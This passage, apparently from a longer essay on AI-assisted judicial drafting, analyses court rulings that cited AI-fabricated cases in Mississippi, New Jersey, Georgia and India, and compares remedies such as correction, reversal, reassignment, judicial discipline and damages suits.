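Reviewers also did better when they formed a view before seeing the machine's advice. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged defendants in mock criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. When the advice was wrong, participants who had judged the case before seeing it were more accurate than those who had seen it first. When the advice was right, seeing it first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the larger second experiment found no significant benefit. The participants were not judges, but the result supports the rule that a judge should reach a provisional result before opening a draft.

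The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Court software often makes corrections harder in this way, because approving a draft may take one click while rejecting it means writing a new ruling. A court could reduce the imbalance by having the software also draft the alternative outcome, or by asking the judge to enter an answer on each disputed point before either draft appears.

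Reviewers add the most when they have information that the machine lacks. The radiologists whom AI predictions failed to help did better when they had contextual information about the patient. A judge who has watched the roofer testify, or has read the email that the software could not read, has the same kind of advantage. A judge who sees only the software's summary can offer no more than a second opinion on the same incomplete material.

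A checklist like the one in Los Angeles could help judges catch omissions. The assistant there has to support each requirement with evidence from the file and flag any requirement for which it finds too little. In the roofer's case, a checklist could include whether the homeowner gave him a chance to make repairs and which document shows it. If the software missed the email, it would have to leave that line without a source, and the judge would know which document to look for among the forty attachments.

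## What follows when a judge's review fails

An incorrect ruling binds the parties until someone notices the mistake and a court corrects it. In the café's case that might never happen, because nothing in the draft looks wrong. Invented cases and people are easier to spot, and since 2025 litigants have found them in rulings from American and Indian courts. Judges have then had to decide what should happen to the ruling, the judge who signed it and the parties.

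### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block House Bill 1193, a new Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, the federal judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers the case. Robinson (2026) lists the order's errors in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It attributed to the law four phrases that are not in its text, including "critical race theory", and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes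 because of the law.

Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked that October whether AI had played a part. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) answered that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket, the court's list of filings in the case. His chambers normally puts drafts through several levels of review, including a citation check, but it had posted an early draft without that review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

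A citation check alone would have missed most of the errors, because few of them were in citations. Somebody had to compare the order with the complaint, the evidence and the text of the law to find the rest. The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July, two days after the date on the order.

Wingate's chambers took the order down the next day and posted a corrected version, still dated 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original and mark it as superseded. The court refused, calling the errors "clerical". Wingate later explained that leaving a flawed order on the record might confuse people, including litigants without lawyers, who might cite it in other cases. Marking an order as withdrawn is a better way to address that risk than hiding it, because hiding it keeps readers from seeing what the court got wrong and whether it has corrected everything. Wingate also wrote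 that the docket gave an accurate history of the replacement, but the appeals court found that he had replaced the order without explanation. The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion.

The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. Wingate's explanation that chambers posted the wrong draft accounts for only the first order. Chambers knew that order was full of errors when they issued the second, and either nobody checked the citations again or the check missed the fake case.

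Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printed copy of every case the draft cites. The printing requirement is sensible and takes little work, since staff cannot print a case that does not exist. The new rules would do less to prevent errors like the four missing witnesses unless the second clerk also compares the draft with the file.

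In August 2025, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, extending the block on parts of the law. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, a Fifth Circuit judge asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge. In *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, Arrington (2026) quotes Judge Jerry Smith calling the earlier proceedings "a botch job, to say the least".

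The fabrications Smith listed were in the restraining order, but the appeal was against the later injunction. Smith also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, which is an ordinary reason to overturn a ruling. The decision is therefore weak authority for overturning an American ruling solely because it contains an invented citation. It is unusual because the Fifth Circuit also reassigned the case to another judge, using a power it calls extraordinary and rarely invokes. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only in ending the injunction and in the paragraph that ordered the reassignment.

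The plaintiffs lost the protection they had won, although they had not written the faulty order. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the law is constitutional. A lawyer for the plaintiffs explained in ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) that the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing, or after the court refused one. To block the law again, the plaintiffs must persuade a new judge, who has ten pages of instructions from the Fifth Circuit on how to interpret it.

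### New Jersey, Georgia and Oklahoma

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. About three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to him, pointing out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and included quotations that do not appear in the cases it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. He later blamed an intern who, the Queens Daily Eagle reports, had not disclosed using ChatGPT. Anyone in chambers who read the draft therefore had no special reason to distrust it, but looking up the quotations would have revealed the problem whatever tool had produced them.

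Withdrawing an opinion delays the case but lets the judge reconsider it from the start. A judge who quickly corrects the opinion instead, as in Mississippi, assumes that the result was right and only the text needs fixing.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court's order refusing to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the judge signed it although two of the cases it cited do not exist. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer replied with a brief that cited more invented cases. The appeals court sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. Judges have long signed orders drafted by the winning side, and higher courts have tolerated it, but this judge could have avoided the mistake by looking up just two citations.

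A judge in Oklahoma has also admitted issuing fictitious citations that AI generated, according to the Queens Daily Eagle.

### Four invented precedents in Andhra Pradesh

The Supreme Court of India case *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) arose from a land dispute in Andhra Pradesh. The plaintiffs asked a trial court for an injunction, and the court appointed a lawyer as commissioner to record the property's physical features. The defendants objected to the commissioner's report. On 19 August 2025, the trial court rejected their objections and cited four nonexistent precedents.

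The defendants complained to the state's High Court. It accepted that AI had generated the four cases and recorded a word of caution. It then considered the dispute on its merits and upheld the trial court's decision on 21 January 2026.

The Supreme Court took a much more serious view in an order of 27 February, declaring that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, "not an error in the decision making". It stopped the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report for the time being, asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist it. The order opened an inquiry but did not decide the defendants' appeal.

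Accounts differ on who introduced the four cases. The Supreme Court's order refers to the trial court "deploying" them, but *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that a litigant had cited them. The difference matters for discipline because a judge who pastes a chatbot's answer into a ruling has taken on the research and done it badly, while one who repeats a citation from a party's brief has trusted the parties, as most judges do every day.

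At a hearing on 5 May, the Supreme Court asked the Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, to form a committee of experts. It made no formal order and postponed the case until 26 May. The Court does not appear to have issued a final ruling in *Gummadi*, but on 2 July the same two judges, P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, answered its central question in another case.

### Whether a right result can rest on invented reasons

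The High Court had a reasonable argument for upholding the result. Appeals courts often uphold a ruling that reached the right answer for bad reasons, because sending the case back to get the same answer wastes time. Indian courts have little time to spare, with about 55 million cases pending (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026, *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*). The defendants had also obtained a ruling from a court that knew the four precedents were fake.

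The strength of this argument depends on what the High Court did. If it considered the objections afresh, the result now rests on the High Court's own reasons, and the fake cases matter much less. If it asked only whether the trial court's conclusion was permissible, it deferred to a judgment that the trial court had not properly made. Neither court would then have decided, on real law, whether the objections were good. Some questions also have more than one permissible answer, and a higher court can't tell which one the trial judge would have chosen without the fake cases. The Fifth Circuit judge who asked whether the fake citations had swayed Wingate raised the same difficulty.

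The July case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), concerned a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. In August 2024, a tribunal in Mumbai allowed the bank to begin insolvency proceedings against the guarantor. A suspended director appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability elsewhere. The appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal in September 2025. It cited a clause under which the guarantee would survive a merger and repeated the first tribunal's list of six supporting precedents.

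The Supreme Court looked up all six judgments and found that three do not exist. The other three are real, though one was cited under the wrong name, and none contains the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to it. The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of this material and that the tribunal had found it through its own research.

Narasimha and Aradhe held that a decision relying on invented precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. Courts must set such a decision aside even if only "an iota" of invented material entered the process. The judges compared using invented material in court to releasing methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They overturned both rulings without considering who was right about the guarantee and told the Mumbai tribunal to decide again, preferably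 within two weeks.

A strict rule like this is easy to apply. It also stops a higher court from upholding a careless ruling by guessing that the judge would have reached the same result anyway. Its weakness is that it applies regardless of how much harm the invented material did. Suppose the software in the roofer's case finds the homeowner's email, drafts a correct award of $3,500 and adds one invented precedent that the ruling did not need. Under the Indian rule, the roofer could have the award set aside, and the homeowner would have to fight the case again. The rule would not apply to the wrong draft, which gives the roofer $6,000, because that draft cites only genuine cases.

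The Mumbai tribunal may also reach the same result as before, because the clause in the guarantee is real. If it does, the borrower's creditors and the company will have waited almost two years for a ruling that the tribunal could have justified properly in 2024.

A fairer rule would depend on how the ruling used the invented material. If the material supported a point on which the result depended, or if the higher court can't tell, the losing party should get a new decision. If the result plainly did not depend on it, the court can strike it out openly and let the result stand. This takes more work than the Indian rule, but it keeps a party who was right from suffering for the judge's carelessness. A disciplinary body can decide separately whether the judge committed misconduct, whether or not the ruling stands.

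### What each remedy achieves

The main remedies differ in who has to act and in what the wronged party gets:

| Remedy | Who acts | What the wronged party gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The same judge | An accurate text, usually with the same result | Mississippi, July 2025 |
| Withdrawal | The same judge | A new decision | New Jersey, July 2025 |
| Reversal | A higher court | A new decision, often from the same court | Georgia and Mumbai |
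| Reassignment | A higher court | A new decision from a different judge | Mississippi, October 2026 |
| Discipline | A conduct commission or similar body | No new decision | Proposed in New York |
| Damages | A court hearing a separate lawsuit | Money | Refused in Nevada |

Correction is a quick way to fix a misspelt name or a wrong page number, but it works badly for a draft that nobody reviewed, because the judge who missed the errors also decides how much to correct.

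A higher court can review the ruling afresh, but usually only after months of delay and at the parties' expense. Reassigning the case to another judge takes even more time and money, because the new judge has to learn the file from the beginning. Reassignment makes sense when the errors raise doubts about how the judge runs the case. The way the Mississippi court replaced its first order raised those doubts at least as much as the clerk's use of Perplexity did. If a law clerk had caused one bad draft and the judge had promptly withdrawn it and explained why, there would have been much less reason to reassign the case.

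Overturning a ruling does not discipline the judge who issued it, and the penalties courts have imposed have tended to fall on other people. Wingate wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over his law clerk's conduct. The Georgia court fined the husband's lawyer but not the judge who signed the order. The Fifth Circuit harshly criticised Wingate in public but did not sanction him, whereas a lawyer who files invented citations can face fines and a referral to the bar.

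India's Supreme Court has also moved towards treating judges more gently than lawyers. In February, it described a trial court's reliance on fake judgments as misconduct. In July, it used that word for lawyers who cite such judgments without checking them, but called a judge's reliance on them "a serious lapse". Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments* that the court then told the Bar Council to prescribe disciplinary action for lawyers. It did not assign anyone the same task for judges, although the fake material in that case apparently came from the tribunal itself.

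There are arguments for treating judges and lawyers differently. A lawyer is trying to win for a client and may gain from an invented case, while a judge has nothing to gain from one. Judges might also become slower to admit mistakes if a bad citation could end their careers. But a judge's text has far more force than a lawyer's, and guidance that makes judges personally responsible for every word means little if the law clerk, the intern or the lawyer bears the consequences.

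### Suing the judge

*Phillips v. Parlade*, an August 2026 decision from a federal court in Nevada, makes it very difficult for litigants who believe that software decided their case to sue the judge for damages. Phillips sued a state court judge, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case. Judges have absolute immunity from damages suits over their judicial acts, even malicious or mistaken ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act, and that the judge had acted without any jurisdiction by handing over the whole decision.

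Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before that judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this one concerned Phillips's own case. Navarro did not need to determine whether the judge had used AI, because the lawsuit would fail even if everything Phillips alleged were true.

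Formal control is therefore enough for immunity. The ruling counts as the judge's act because the judge issued it, however little thought went into it. This is consistent with the Indian court's statement that a decision based on fake precedent is no decision, since a court can void a ruling without holding the judge liable for it.

Judges are immune from lawsuits for good reason. About half of all litigants lose, and if they could sue, judges would spend their time defending old rulings and might favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue them. Eugene Volokh notes in the American magazine Reason that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal, ask a higher court for an order directed at the judge, or file a disciplinary complaint.

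Each of these routes requires evidence, though, which Phillips would have difficulty getting. A lawsuit is one of the few procedures in which one side can demand the other's records, but immunity normally ends the case before that stage. Phillips's unsuccessful argument is close to the view that some judicial tasks must stay with the judge. It might well do better on appeal, but only if he could prove what happened in chambers.

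### The New York discipline bill

State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would specifically make it misconduct for a New York judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or case law that do not exist. According to the Queens Daily Eagle, the bill does not forbid judges to use AI. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, the only body in the state that can publicly admonish a judge or remove one from the bench, would investigate and determine how far the judge was to blame, whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey, who believes the law would be the first of its kind in the country, plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

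The bill assigns blame better than the Indian rule. The commission could distinguish a judge who never looks anything up from one who missed a single false citation in a long career, and it would not have to overturn a sound ruling to punish the judge who wrote it. The parties would still have to appeal to change the result.

However, the bill as reported defines misconduct narrowly, as invented law only. It would cover the *Cousins* citation in Mississippi, but not the 11 false plaintiffs and the four missing witnesses, which were invented facts. It also would not help the café's owner, because the draft with the wrong payment date cites only real cases. Judges who want to avoid discipline would have a strong reason to look up every citation but no new reason to check the bank statement. Commissions can usually punish serious neglect under their general rules, which may close the gap, but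 a specific rule tends to get more attention.

### What the known failures can show

In Mississippi, New Jersey, Georgia and both Indian cases, someone on the losing side raised the problem. Several of these litigants had unusual resources. The state of Mississippi has its own legal department, CorMedix had a team of lawyers, and a senior advocate represented the company director in India's Supreme Court. Even so, nearly two years passed between the Mumbai tribunal's ruling and the Supreme Court's. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* reports that over 85% of Indian litigation ends in the district courts, and errors in those cases may never reach a judge who looks for them.

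The known errors are also a misleading sample of those AI causes, because invented cases are much easier to find than overlooked evidence. Suppose that in one year 20 rulings cite invented cases and 200 overlook an important document, and people discover half of the first kind and 2% of the second. The public would hear of ten rulings with invented cases and four with overlooked documents, and would probably conclude that invented cases were the bigger problem. These figures are hypothetical, but the defective default judgments in Los Angeles, which an audit uncovered, suggest that the pattern is real.

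The Mumbai tribunal's error falls between these two extremes, since it cited real judgments with invented paragraphs. A word search can check a direct quotation in seconds, so *Phantom Precedents* is too pessimistic when it describes such errors as nearly impossible to detect without reading the whole judgment. That description is closer to the truth when a draft paraphrases a real case's decision incorrectly.

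Human involvement did not prevent the failures in Mumbai and Mississippi. In Mumbai, the members of the first tribunal apparently produced the fake precedents through their own research, and the members of the second repeated them. In Mississippi, chambers had every reason to check the corrected order carefully and still let an invented case through. Supporters of checking and signing can reasonably say that these failures confirm their rule, since proper checking would have caught every invented case. India's Supreme Court drew a similar lesson and called for "a human in the loop at every stage", although the Mumbai case already had humans at every stage.

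Checking also takes time that courts had not expected to spend. Narasimha and Aradhe asked readers to imagine the hardship if a court had to verify every judgment a lawyer cites. Pandit and Zaffar report that India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, has said court staff already have to do this, so AI is adding to their work.

The cases provide less evidence about whether judges gave up the decision itself. Wingate maintained that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The remark may have been sarcastic, but nobody outside Wingate's chambers could have determined from the published orders whether he had given up the decision. If a rule had required him to record a provisional result before the clerk opened Perplexity, the Fifth Circuit could at least have compared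 that result with the draft.

These events most support people who rely on records and objections to catch errors. The state's lawyers found what chambers had missed in two days because the order named its supposed plaintiffs and witnesses. The appeals judges could trace the changes only because those lawyers had kept a copy. But the state was objecting to errors visible in a published order. If the clerk's AI summary had left out a genuine declaration, the order might have given the state nothing to object to.

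None of these cases was an automated proceeding, so they don't show how accurately a machine would decide a case before a judge reviewed it. One does show the danger of reviewing only the point a party raises. The company director's challenge to the Mumbai ruling concerned the guarantee, and the appellate tribunal addressed the guarantee but not the precedents.

Under India's rule, if a court let software decide 10,000 debt claims first and the software's standard reasons turned out to cite an invented precedent, all 10,000 rulings would be void, including the thousands that were right.
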